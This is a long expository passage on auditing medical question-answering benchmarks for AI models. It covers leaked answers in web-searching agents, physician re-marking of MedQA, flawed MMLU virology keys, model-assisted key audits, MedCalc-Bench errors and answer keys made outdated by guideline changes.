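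Rerunning a test with a page blocked has its own flaw, because the block also changes what the agent reads next. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, avoid this by planting the leak themselves. They give the agent a source containing either the correct answer or a similar wrong one and keep everything else the same. Three open models were 19.1 to 25.9 points more accurate with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, so their scores depended on which answer the source contained. The gap can't separate how much the correct answer helped from how much the wrong one hurt. The questions were general ones based on Wikipedia, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure how often agents encounter leaks that nobody planted.

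### Keeping the answers out of reach

The simplest defence is to block websites known to host the test. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to the agent's queries, the search results and the pages the agent tries to open. It blocks dataset pages on Hugging Face, GitHub repositories and any address containing a benchmark's name. However, no list will cover every forum and flashcard site, and broad rules also remove useful pages. For example, a ban on addresses containing "test" would hide much of the web's information on diagnostic tests. For this reason, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, followed its blocklist with a model judge that audited all 60 runs.

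Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that later pages had contributed to them, although the filter could miss pages with no recorded date. The method suits questions written from scratch, but it would do little for MedQA, whose questions were already on study websites when its builders collected them. It would also hide new treatment guidelines from the agent.

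A stricter defence is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same material and researchers can repeat the test later under the same conditions. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this with documents that people have checked. Scores still depend on the search tool. GPT-5 got 55.9% with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with a better tool, so models need to use the same tool when they are compared. A closed collection also can't test how well an agent handles the unreliable pages it would find on the open web.

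A closed collection can contain the answers too. Valyu, which had no leaks on MedQA, appears to search curated sources such as PubMed instead of the general web. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, so Wang and colleagues tested Valyu on 100 of them. They found leaks for 65, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 78%). In the *CLEAR* study, a keyword search of a local medical collection retrieved the source abstract for 55.0% of PubMedQA's questions, compared with 42.4% for web search.

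Wang, Zhao and Chen regard retrieving a question's source abstract as normal behaviour for a good search tool, and distinguish it from finding the test question itself. That is reasonable for a product meant to find evidence, but the abstract includes the conclusion that PubMedQA withholds. In this study the benefit of retrieval was small at most: o3-mini scored 79.4% with no retrieval, 82.0% with the local collection and 77.8% with web results alone. Testers can use PubMed numbers to exclude each question's source article, though later reviews may still repeat its conclusion.

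Publishing the search records lets outsiders look for leaks that the developers missed. Commercial agents often provide only a summary and a list of web addresses, so outsiders can't tell when an agent found an answer or whether it used that answer. But full records contain the test questions and sometimes their answers, so publishing them can create new leaks, as Han and colleagues warn. Research papers can also leak questions, and one address on the list of patterns for MedXpertQA leads to a paper that reprints some of the benchmark's questions.

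Gating, which makes people register before downloading a dataset, has already failed for HLE. Users had uploaded open copies of the gated dataset, some without the marker text that helps developers exclude the test from training data. Gating also makes the benchmark harder for honest researchers to use, and it can't protect questions that were public before the dataset existed.

Test builders can check for that earlier exposure before they choose their questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a method that searches the web for the first 150 characters of each question and examines the top five results. It flags a question if the extracts contain more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. It flagged 13.8% of 513 questions drawn from all MMLU subjects. The check is best suited to borrowed questions, because running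 it on unpublished ones would send their text to an outside search company.

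## Having physicians re-mark the test

Having qualified people answer the questions again is the most direct way to find out whether the recorded answers are right, which checks for leaked questions don't show. This is affordable for a test of MedQA's size, but the result depends on who the raters are, what they see before they answer and how the researchers combine their votes.

### How Google re-marked MedQA

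The fullest audit of MedQA is by Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, the paper that introduced Med-Gemini, Google's successor to Med-PaLM 2. They recruited 18 primary care physicians and collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 test questions. They chose doctors in the US because the questions imitate the US licensing examination. Each rating had two steps:

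1. **With the key hidden.** The physician read the question and its four options, and selected every option that was appropriate, or none. The physician then reported whether the question referred to anything missing, such as a figure or laboratory results, and whether having it would change the answer.
2. **With the key shown.** The physician saw the recorded answer and could revise the selection.

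The point at which a doctor sees the answer key affects the results. A doctor who already knows that the answer is "adenosine" may not notice that the electrocardiogram is missing, because the answer makes the case look clear. But if doctors never see the key, they can't correct their own slips, and the researchers would mistake some of those slips for errors in the key.

| Flaw | What counted as a vote for it | Share of questions under unanimous voting |
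|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The physician reported, before seeing the key, that something was missing | 3.8% (about 48 questions) |
| Key error | The physician's selection still left out the recorded answer after the key was shown | 2.9% (about 37) |
| Ambiguity | The physician selected more than one option after the key was shown | 0.7% (about 9) |

In the invented case of the woman with palpitations, if the key mistakenly said "oral warfarin", a physician would choose adenosine and keep that answer after seeing the key, which is a vote for a key error. If the question said "an electrocardiogram is shown" but had no picture, the physician would vote for missing information. But if the case never gave her blood pressure, the physician might not report it, because the form asked only about missing material that the question refers to. The physician might instead select both adenosine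 and the electric shock, and the question would count as ambiguous. To catch such omissions, an auditor should also ask, "What else would you need to know?"

The physicians averaged 255 seconds per question, and 98% of them finished a typical question in under ten minutes. At three ratings per question, that comes to about 270 hours of work, or 15 hours per physician. They were not told to look anything up, but they were free to.

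### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Individual physicians objected to the recorded answers far more often than the figures in the table suggest. Their separate verdicts on key errors matched the unanimous verdict 87.6% of the time. Every physician agrees with a unanimous objection, so nearly all the mismatches must be objections that not all the raters shared. Adding these to the 2.9% that were unanimous implies that a single physician rejected the recorded answer about 15% of the time. The researchers therefore had to decide how many physicians must object before an answer counts as an error.

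Saab and colleagues used resampling to measure how much this decision matters. For each question, they drew three ratings at random and applied a voting rule to decide whether to remove it. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. Med-Gemini's accuracy on the full test was 91.1%. It rose to 91.8% when all three ratings had to favor removing a question, and to 92.9% when a majority was enough. The majority rule removed up to 20.9% of the test, or about 266 questions.

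Part of that large number comes from the way they drew the committees. They drew with replacement, so the same rating could fill two or three of the seats. For a question with exactly three ratings, the chances of removal are:

| Physicians who object | Removed under unanimous voting | Removed under majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

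A resampled majority therefore removes about a quarter of the questions to which only one physician objected. Resampling shows reasonably well how much the result depends on the particular raters, but an auditor making a final list of questions to delete should count the actual votes instead.

The best voting rule depends on how the flagged questions will be used. Suppose 40 of 1,273 answer keys are wrong, and each physician rejects a wrong key 70% of the time and a correct key 10% of the time. If three physicians err independently, a unanimous vote flags about 14 of the 40 wrong keys and one correct key. A majority vote flags about 31 wrong keys but also about 34 correct ones, so more than half of its flags are mistakes. Unanimity works better for choosing questions to delete without further review, while a majority, or even a single objection, works better for choosing questions for specialists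 to examine.

Med-Gemini also matched the recorded answer on roughly four in five of the discarded questions. It missed about 113 questions on the full test and about 97 after the unanimous filter, so the 90 or so discarded questions account for only about 16 of its errors. Saab and colleagues are right that its mistakes were disproportionately common among the flawed questions, but most of its mistakes were on questions that passed the audit.

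Only removing the questions with suspected answer-key errors had much effect on Med-Gemini's score. Removing ambiguous questions, or those with missing information, made no significant difference. Many questions with a missing picture may have been answerable without it. Med-Gemini had also trained on MedQA's training questions, so it may have learned how such questions are usually answered and not needed the missing evidence.

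### What the raters knew before they saw the key

Before the physicians saw the answer key, two physicians' answers overlapped by only about 50% on average. After they saw it, the overlap was about 75%. These figures are less reassuring about the audit's reliability than the high agreement on whether a question is flawed.

An overlap of 50% is low for people judging whether an answer key is right. Suppose each physician picks one option and wrong picks are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If each physician is right with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3, which equals 0.5 when *p* is about 0.68. This is a rough estimate, since the physicians could select several options and the paper doesn't report their accuracy. But it suggests they matched the key about two-thirds of the time, well below Med-Gemini's 91%. That would be unsurprising, because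 the questions cover many specialties and the physicians were primary care doctors, years out of medical school, answering in about four minutes.

The rise to 75% may have occurred because the recorded answer reminded physicians of something they had forgotten, in which case their second set of answers is better. Or they may have deferred to the key because it looked official, in which case the audit missed some real errors. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but an auditor could do so by showing a deliberately wrong "recorded answer" for perhaps one question in twenty and counting how often the physicians accept it.

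Physicians who never see the answer key can't defer to it, but this makes errors in the key harder to recognise. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 MedQA questions without ever seeing the key. The clinicians could search online and reported taking a median of 29 minutes per question, about seven times as long as Google's raters. Each still matched the key on only 51% to 59% of the questions, and on 97 questions neither clinician chose the key's answer.

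The 30% figure can't be taken as the share of wrong keys in MedQA, because Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 found hard. Its answers disagreed with the key on 80% of them, and a selection like this will contain a higher share of wrong keys than the full benchmark. Most of the clinicians were also based in the UK, where recommended practice sometimes differs from US practice. The researchers say they can't tell whether the 97 questions are hard, have a wrong key or reflect this difference, so they marked them as unreliable and reported results for the other 222.

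The clinicians also saw GPT-4's full argument for its answer, which may have swayed them. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who had answered every question, then agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The others' agreement rates didn't change. An audit should therefore hide the model's answer from raters, at least until they have chosen their own.

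### Virology and the other medical subjects in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each of the 5,700 questions as sound or as having one of five kinds of flaw. Annotators checked for the flaws in a fixed order, so that they judged the key only after establishing that the question could be answered: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong key.

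| Subject | Sound questions, of 100 checked | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 33 wrong keys, 14 unclear questions, 4 with no correct option, 4 with several, 2 with unclear options |
| College medicine | 96 | 2 unclear questions, 1 with no correct option, 1 wrong key |
| College biology | 98 | 1 unclear question, 1 wrong key |
| Anatomy | 99 | 1 wrong key |
| Clinical knowledge | 99 | 1 unclear question |
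| Professional medicine | 99 | 1 unclear question |
| Medical genetics | 100 | None |

The virology section is by far the most flawed in MMLU. Many of its wrong answer keys belong to easy questions, such as one on what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were mixed up when they were extracted from the source, usually a virology textbook. If so, much of the section could be corrected by checking the keys against the textbook, without consulting a virologist.

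Medical researchers don't normally use the virology questions, though. In the six subjects they do use, the audit found 9 flawed questions out of 600. Weighting each subject by its size gives an estimated error rate of about 1.5%, compared with 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. The virology figure therefore doesn't apply to the medical MMLU scores that researchers normally report.

The 1.5% may be too low. The annotators were the paper's authors, not a panel of physicians. They searched for each question's original source and, where they found it, assessed the answer given there. They also had instructions to use their own judgement and to consult textbooks or bodies such as the World Health Organization. This procedure catches copying errors well, but someone without clinical training will rarely overrule a source that is itself wrong. This may partly explain why MMLU's professional medicine questions,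 which are practice questions for the US licensing exam, had a flaw rate of 1%, while Google's physicians found a rate of 7.4% in MedQA. The sample is also small, and one flaw in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

Gema and colleagues had three people label the virology questions, and the annotators didn't always agree. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another team would probably find a somewhat different number of flaws, though still a very large one.

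They also report that removing flawed questions changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, went from 16th in virology to joint first. But only 43 virology questions were sound, and one question separated the four models tied for first from the three tied for fifth, so the change in ranking is much less convincing than the change in scores. The ten models in the comparison scored 55% to 60% on all the virology questions and 86% to 93% on the sound ones.

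### One physician's review of four benchmarks

For *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues had a practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA, a set drawn from Spanish specialist-training examinations. The physician judged whether each question was clear, gave enough information and had appropriate options. The paper includes examples with the physician's comments but no error rates, so it shows what kinds of flaws exist but not how common they are.

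Several of the MedMCQA examples look like copying errors. One asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop that widens the pupil, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 with no units. The options may have been 1% to 4% before a spreadsheet converted them to decimals. Another asks when "Blockers" are indicated, probably because a program dropped the Greek letter from "β-blockers". A knowledgeable reader could guess what these two questions mean. A third, which asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, is impossible to answer because its four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D".

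In MedQA, the physician objected to three questions with missing material. One asks what else a doctor would probably find in a young woman who is embarrassed about her nails, and refers to a missing photograph, without which there is almost no information to answer from. Another asks for the next step in treating a 63-year-old man with chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55. The physician considered it unanswerable without the missing electrocardiogram. But a fast, irregular heartbeat with low blood pressure and chest pain is a standard reason for an immediate electric shock, so many doctors would choose that option, if it was offered, without seeing the electrocardiogram. Google's follow-up question, whether the missing material would change the answer, is meant to distinguish these two cases.

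The answer to one CareQA question is incomplete but not wrong. A diabetic patient has a fever and a large, painful swelling near the anus with dying skin, and the options include surgical drainage and "broad-spectrum antibiotic and wait". The physician agreed with surgery but said the patient should also get antibiotics. Surgery is still the best of the four options, so the weakness is in the question rather than the answer key.

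One of the PubMedQA examples, "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", isn't a question. It looks like one of the machine-made questions in PubMedQA's training set. Researchers don't use that set for scoring, so such examples are weak evidence of the test's quality.

When only one physician reviews a question, there is no way to tell a flaw in the question from that physician's opinion, as the case of the man with chest pain shows. A single reviewer is still useful for a first pass, since flaws such as a missing photograph are obvious to anyone who looks.

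### Deleting, correcting or accepting several answers

Deleting a flawed question is the simplest response, and the only sensible one when essential material can't be recovered. It requires less expertise than correction because the reviewer doesn't have to supply the right answer. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) used medical students to remove bad questions from several datasets. One question asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, and the key gave the ninth instead of the fifth. The students deleted the question, although changing one letter in the key would have corrected it.

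An audit may delete questions that are merely hard. Google's physicians agreed with each other less on the questions that Med-Gemini got wrong, where their initial answers overlapped by 36%, compared with 51% on the rest. Some of those questions have bad answer keys, and others are probably good questions that most primary care doctors can't answer. Deleting either kind raises the model's score, so the rise from 91.1% to 92.9% isn't evidence that the deleted questions were flawed. A test cleaned in this way could lose the questions that best distinguish specialists from generalists.

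An auditor can use the physicians' vote as a screen and send every flagged question to a specialist in the field, who can consult references and must write down why the key is wrong. The auditor removes a question only if that reason holds up. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who used models to find suspect questions, describe them only as "warranting review" because no clinician had judged them. The same wording suits questions that a few generalists have voted against. The auditor should also send the specialist a random sample of unflagged questions to estimate how many errors the screen missed.

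Correcting a question keeps it in the test but requires more confidence in the new answer. The reviewers of *MedXpertQA* corrected questions before release, and in its text part they found 399 with options that didn't fit. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in medical reasoning, 86 physicians in China annotated nearly 15,000 candidate questions, and a different physician checked almost every record. *MedPRMBench* accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 questions that failed this check. The check guards against careless corrections, but it also removes questions where the physician was right and the models were wrong, which are the most valuable for testing models.

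Examination boards can get corrections more cheaply from candidates, who have a strong reason to complain about a bad key. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues report that the Iranian authorities settled the answers in PersianMedQA after expert review, a period of public comment and a final correction. Benchmark builders who use official exam papers should copy the key issued after appeals, not the one published on the day of the exam.

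Accepting several answers is fairer when two options are equally defensible, but reviewers can easily accept too many. Excluding questions with missing information or key errors, Google's physicians selected an average of 1.07 options per question before seeing the key and 1.12 afterwards. Some apparently added the key's answer to their own instead of switching to it. Most MedQA questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, and a second option can be acceptable without being the best. Each extra accepted answer also makes guessing easier, and a blind guess has a 50% chance of being marked correct when two of four options are accepted.

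Partial credit is a compromise for questions on which experts disagree. In SCT-Public, one of the tests in *Medmarks*, the test-taker rates on a five-point scale how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. A panel of experienced clinicians answers first. The panel's most common answer earns full marks, and the others earn marks in proportion to how many clinicians chose them. If six of ten clinicians choose "more likely", three choose "much more likely" and one chooses "no change", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. This keeps the experts' disagreement in the score, but it requires recruiting a panel for every question.

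### Whether anyone uses the corrected versions

Most published scores still rely on the original answer keys. Saab and colleagues themselves use the unfiltered 91.1% as Med-Gemini's headline result. Two years later, Nananukul and Kejriwal scored models on the full MedQA test split, and Warner and colleagues kept the original datasets in their suite despite the flaws their physician had found. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cleaned and de-duplicated MedMCQA's validation split, which removed 341 questions, but still marked its model against the original answers.

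The main reason is probably that scores on a corrected test can't be compared with older scores on the original. MMLU-Redux avoids this problem by leaving MMLU's key unchanged and storing the type of flaw, and sometimes a suggested answer, in separate columns. Researchers can then score a model with and without the flawed questions. If they have kept the model's individual answers, they can rescore it without running it again.

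MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose builders filtered out flawed questions and added more answer options. Researchers use it, and *Medmarks* includes its health questions. But Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's original errors were still in MMLU-Pro.

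## Finding errors with models, and keys that go out of date

Google's physicians needed about 270 hours to check 1,273 questions. Researchers can reduce this work by using models to shortlist questions, because a question that every strong model gets "wrong" is more likely than most to have an incorrect key. The shortlist costs almost nothing extra, since researchers have already collected the models' answers to compute the scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to run twelve models over all 3,076 questions in their four benchmarks.

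### Questions that every model misses

All twelve models gave the recorded answer to 1,448 of the questions (47%), and all twelve missed 107 (3.5%).

| Benchmark | Questions | Missed by all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 (0.9%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |
| MedBullets | 303 | 5 (1.7%) |

If a question is sound but too hard for every model, we might expect the models' wrong answers to be scattered. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, we would expect this on about 20 questions, mostly from PubMedQA, which has only two wrong answers per question. The models' shared answer may be right and the key wrong. But it could also be a good distractor that fools models as it fools students, or the models could have learned the same mistake from web pages they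 all trained on.

Nananukul and Kejriwal read through these questions and found three recurring patterns:

- **Damaged text.** One MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a child's lower molar, and an option begins "All buccal cusp are fo same size>". Ten of the twelve models chose A, but the key is B.
- **A natural reading that leads away from the key.** In a question about emergency steps, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help. The key says to check the pulse. Two of the options are also cut off partway through.
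- **"Yes" or "maybe".** One PubMedQA question asks whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. All twelve models answered "yes", and the key is "maybe".

### A model as the auditor

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys to 612 questions. These were the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 controls drawn at random from those that every model answered correctly. They shuffled the questions together and hid the other models' answers. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key. They told a second reviewer, also Opus 5.5, to defend the key, and kept a flag only if this reviewer rejected the key too. They kept 125 of the 136 initial flags.

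| Questions | Audited | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 | 65 (61%) |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 flags are for plainly wrong keys. Most are for questions with more than one defensible answer or unclear wording, where a clinician might well agree with the key.

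Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied. Every model had missed 65 of the questions, so removing those could not affect the order. Removing the other 60 could have, but their effects mostly cancelled out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal say that the 107 missed questions put the highest attainable score about 3.5 points below 100%. Their own audit suggests a smaller effect, because it upheld the key on 42 of them, which a flawless candidate would get right. The other 65 lower the maximum by at most 2.1 points, although flawed questions elsewhere in the set would lower it further.

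The audit also shows why agreement among models isn't enough to overturn a key. At least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key for 94 questions, but the auditor upheld the flag on only 59 of them. Adopting the majority answer every time would have contradicted the auditor on at least a third of these questions. The auditor is itself a language model, so it may share the other models' mistakes, and no clinician reviewed its decisions.

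The 60 controls show that Opus 5.5 doesn't reject keys indiscriminately. But they were easy questions, so they are weak evidence of how often it wrongly rejects the key to a hard one. The sample is also small. Even with no flags, up to about 5% of the questions that every model solved, or roughly 70, could be flawed. A shortlist of missed questions would leave these out. If all the models have memorised a wrong key, they will all match it, and the question will look easy.

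Even so, checking only the 125 flagged questions would take far less time. At the pace of Google's physicians, three ratings per question would take about 27 hours, compared with about 650 hours for the full set.

Building a "hard" benchmark from the questions that models fail also collects questions with wrong answer keys. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, drew 862 questions from eight datasets, keeping those that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set and 32.2% on the hard part. Such a filter lets in items like the question about the nerve for chewing, which medical students removed. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from wrong keys that nobody caught.

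### MedCalc-Bench, whose key models helped to write

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. It covers 55 calculations and has 1,047 test questions. To produce the key, GPT-3.5 matched the notes to suitable calculations, GPT-4 extracted the values, and scripts did the arithmetic. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the key.

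Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked this key in three stages:

1. **Audit.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, saw the notes, the question, the recorded answer and the values behind it. It reviewed each question five times, and a flag needed at least four votes. It flagged 279 answers (26.6%), and a physician who checked seven of the flags agreed with all seven.
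2. **Recalculation.** The same model worked out each answer again from the notes and the question alone, with a search tool and a calculator program. Five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the key by more than 5%, and another 66 had no computable answer. Together they make up 27.3% of the test.
3. **Physicians.** Three physicians took 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, one physician per question, and in most cases calculated the answer without seeing either version. The new answers matched theirs on 37 questions and the original key on 10.

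One of the errors is easy to reconstruct. The question asks for the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes give sodium as 136, chloride as 101 and bicarbonate as 5, so the uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The usual correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre by which albumin falls below 4. The notes don't give albumin, and GPT-4 used the haemoglobin value, 17.1, instead. The recorded answer is therefore 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, but the right answer is that the corrected gap can't be calculated.

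In another case, the question asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar. The arithmetic is correct, but the question makes no sense because the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Elsewhere, a script counted one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice.

#### How far to trust the error rate

The first two stages produced almost the same error rate, but both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they could share its mistakes. The physicians' review is better evidence, though it covers only the largest disagreements. If the key were wrong as often in all 286 suspect cases as in the 50 the physicians reviewed, about 22% of the test would have a wrong answer. The error rate is probably lower among the smaller disagreements, but the 160 questions for which Gemini never settled on an answer may contain more errors. Ye and colleagues also cite another team's clinician review, which recommended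 removing only 10.3% of the test questions.

The physicians judged that the model's answers were also wrong in 13 of the 50 cases. Replacing the old key with the model's answers would improve the key on these questions, but about a quarter of the replacements would still need correcting.

#### Effects on scores and on training

The makers of MedCalc-Bench began releasing revised versions in November 2025. Ye and colleagues ran two Claude models on the original and on version 1.2. Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on the original and 65.3% on the revision, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% and 80.5%. The revision also changed some of the patient notes, so corrected answers may not explain the whole rise. Anthropic had published scores of 47.9% and 54.4% for these models without naming the version, and Ye and colleagues infer from their own results that it probably used the original.

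A bad key does further damage when developers train models on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The copy rewarded for matching the original answers scored 62.6% on the test, while the copy rewarded for matching the recalculated answers scored 71.4%.

However, the test also used recalculated answers. If Gemini always took the first blood pressure in the notes, for example, the second copy could have learned to do the same and scored higher as a result. The experiment shows that the choice of key changes what a model learns. Scoring both copies against physicians' answers would better show how much of the 9-point gap is real improvement.

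### How a correct key expires

Some keys were right when they were written but have since gone out of date. For example, the eighth edition of the standard staging rules classed a 3.5 cm lung tumour as stage IIIA if it had spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side, but no further. The ninth edition, which took effect on 1 January 2025, classes the same tumour as stage IIIB, so the answer "IIIA" became wrong on that date. Stage IIIB is more often treated with chemotherapy and radiation instead of surgery.

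The right answer can also depend on where the doctor works. One MedCalc-Bench calculation converts a dose of methadone into the equivalent dose of morphine. In older US federal guidance, the conversion factor for daily doses above 60 mg was 12, and in the current guidance it is 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still published the older rule, so a question that doesn't specify a date or place has two defensible answers.

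Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, show how an outdated answer key can lower an up-to-date model's score. They trained four versions of Qwen3-4B on the same updates from current US cancer guidelines, using a different question format for each. They then tested the four models on MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on the 2024 guidelines. Experts found that 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still agreed with current guidance, but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions did. The last column below shows results on SEER-Bench, the team's own set of cancer-staging cases with a current key.

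| Training format | MedGUIDE, liver | MedGUIDE, lung (mostly expired) | SEER-Bench, lung (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.1% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Matching several cases to shared options | 82.1% | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Selecting all correct options | 72.6% | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Filling in a blank | 66.4% | 28.7% | 55.1% |
| Short answer | 67.9% | 26.8% | 53.2% |

All four updated models did better than the base model on liver cancer and current lung cancer staging, but worse on the expired lung cancer questions. The model that scored best on the current key scored worst on the expired one. One of these questions describes a woman with untreated metastatic lung cancer and a HER2 mutation. The old answer was standard drug treatment, while the current one also allows zongertinib, a drug that targets the mutation.

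One lung cancer test covers treatment and the other covers staging, so the age of the key isn't the only difference between them. When the team repeated the work with a Llama model, the version trained by filling in blanks was an exception, and its score on the expired questions rose from 36.4% to 42.4%.

High scores on the same lung cancer questions are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% without extra training. If the other 56.2% of the questions now have a different right answer, a model that always gave the current answer could score at most 43.8%, so Gemini must have given the expired answer to at least 41% of the questions. It may have learned the old guidelines, or the current answer may not have been among the options. In either case, the score does not measure how well it would advise a patient today.

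Opus 5.5's audit judged only three keys outdated among the 552 difficult questions from the four sets, which may understate how common outdated keys are in the older benchmarks. A model can miss a recent change in guidance, and a question never reached the shortlist if all twelve models still gave the old answer.

### A dated key that was still wrong

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian rules on matters such as subsidised medicines, billing and vaccination. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote every answer from a published source. Each question carries the source's web address, the date he read it, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program later reopens each source and checks that the sentence is still there.

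The program missed one wrong key. The question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after one episode of rheumatic fever that has not damaged the heart. Epstein took the answer, 10 years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the national guideline had changed the minimum to 5 years in 2020. Nineteen models were marked wrong for giving the current figure, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. The program probably missed the error because an old article's wording stays the same after the guideline changes. Epstein found it during a later analysis and corrected the key in October 2026.

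A vote among the models would have caught this error, but it would have spoiled other keys that were right:

| Question | What most models answered | Was the original key right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatic fever | 19 of 28 gave the current rule | No |
| A vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults | 25 of 28 gave an older rule | Yes |
| A billing rule | 8 of 9 agreed on an answer that the source contradicts | Yes |

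The votes look alike, and only checking the source can distinguish them. Models are especially unreliable on rules that have changed. Of the 153 wrong answers from the first round of testing that Epstein could classify, 66% were superseded Australian rules.

All 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly once they were given the text of the rule. Across the benchmark, models failed 791 times in the main comparison, and they corrected 684 of those failures (86%) when they had the rule. A model that audits a key should therefore read the current source first. For the rheumatic fever question, Epstein had supplied the 2017 text, which was out of date and would have led an auditor to confirm the wrong answer.

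A few wrong keys can change the conclusion of a test this small. Epstein wanted to know whether the best model was clearly above or below 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 scored questions right, which was too close to 95% to tell. If two of those 127 keys were wrong, the model would be clearly below 95%. So far the keys are based on one doctor's reading of the rules, and Epstein plans an independent review.

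### A procedure for checking and dating a key

Models can do the searching in such an audit, but clinicians should make the decisions. For a builder with a few thousand questions and a limited budget for physicians, the work could go as follows:

1. **Record the basis of every answer.** Store the source, its edition, the supporting sentence, the date and the country. If the answer comes from a calculation, store the formula too.
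2. **Make a shortlist.** Run models from several developers and pick out the questions where most of them reject the key or the best ones disagree. Add a random sample of the rest, including some that every model got right.
3. **Audit the shortlist with a model that has the current source.** It should answer before it sees the key. A second run should then try to defend the key.
4. **Send the flagged questions to clinicians in the right specialty.** Mix in some unflagged ones, both hard and easy, and hide the models' answers. Two clinicians should judge each question independently, with "cannot be determined" as a possible answer.
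5. **Publish the result as a new version.** Keep the old answers beside the new ones, as MMLU-Redux does, and report scores under both.
6. **Check for new editions.** Look for a newer guideline, not just for the old sentence on the old page.

How often to repeat the last step depends on the subject. According to Huang and colleagues, the US liver cancer guideline changes one to three times a year and the lung cancer guideline four to six times. A yearly check would therefore leave some lung cancer answers out of date for months.

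## Deciding whether scores still separate models

In 2020, the best baseline that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of MedQA's English test questions correctly, about 12 points better than random guessing. By late 2024 a model had reached 96.0%, and scores have hardly moved since. Anyone comparing two leading models on such a test needs to know how large a gap must be to show a real difference between them, and how high a score can go.

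### From 36.7% to 96%

| Date | Model and method | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best baseline in the MedQA paper | 36.7% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM, the base of Med-PaLM | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 with five solved examples | 81.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini with web search | 91.1% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | 96.0% |
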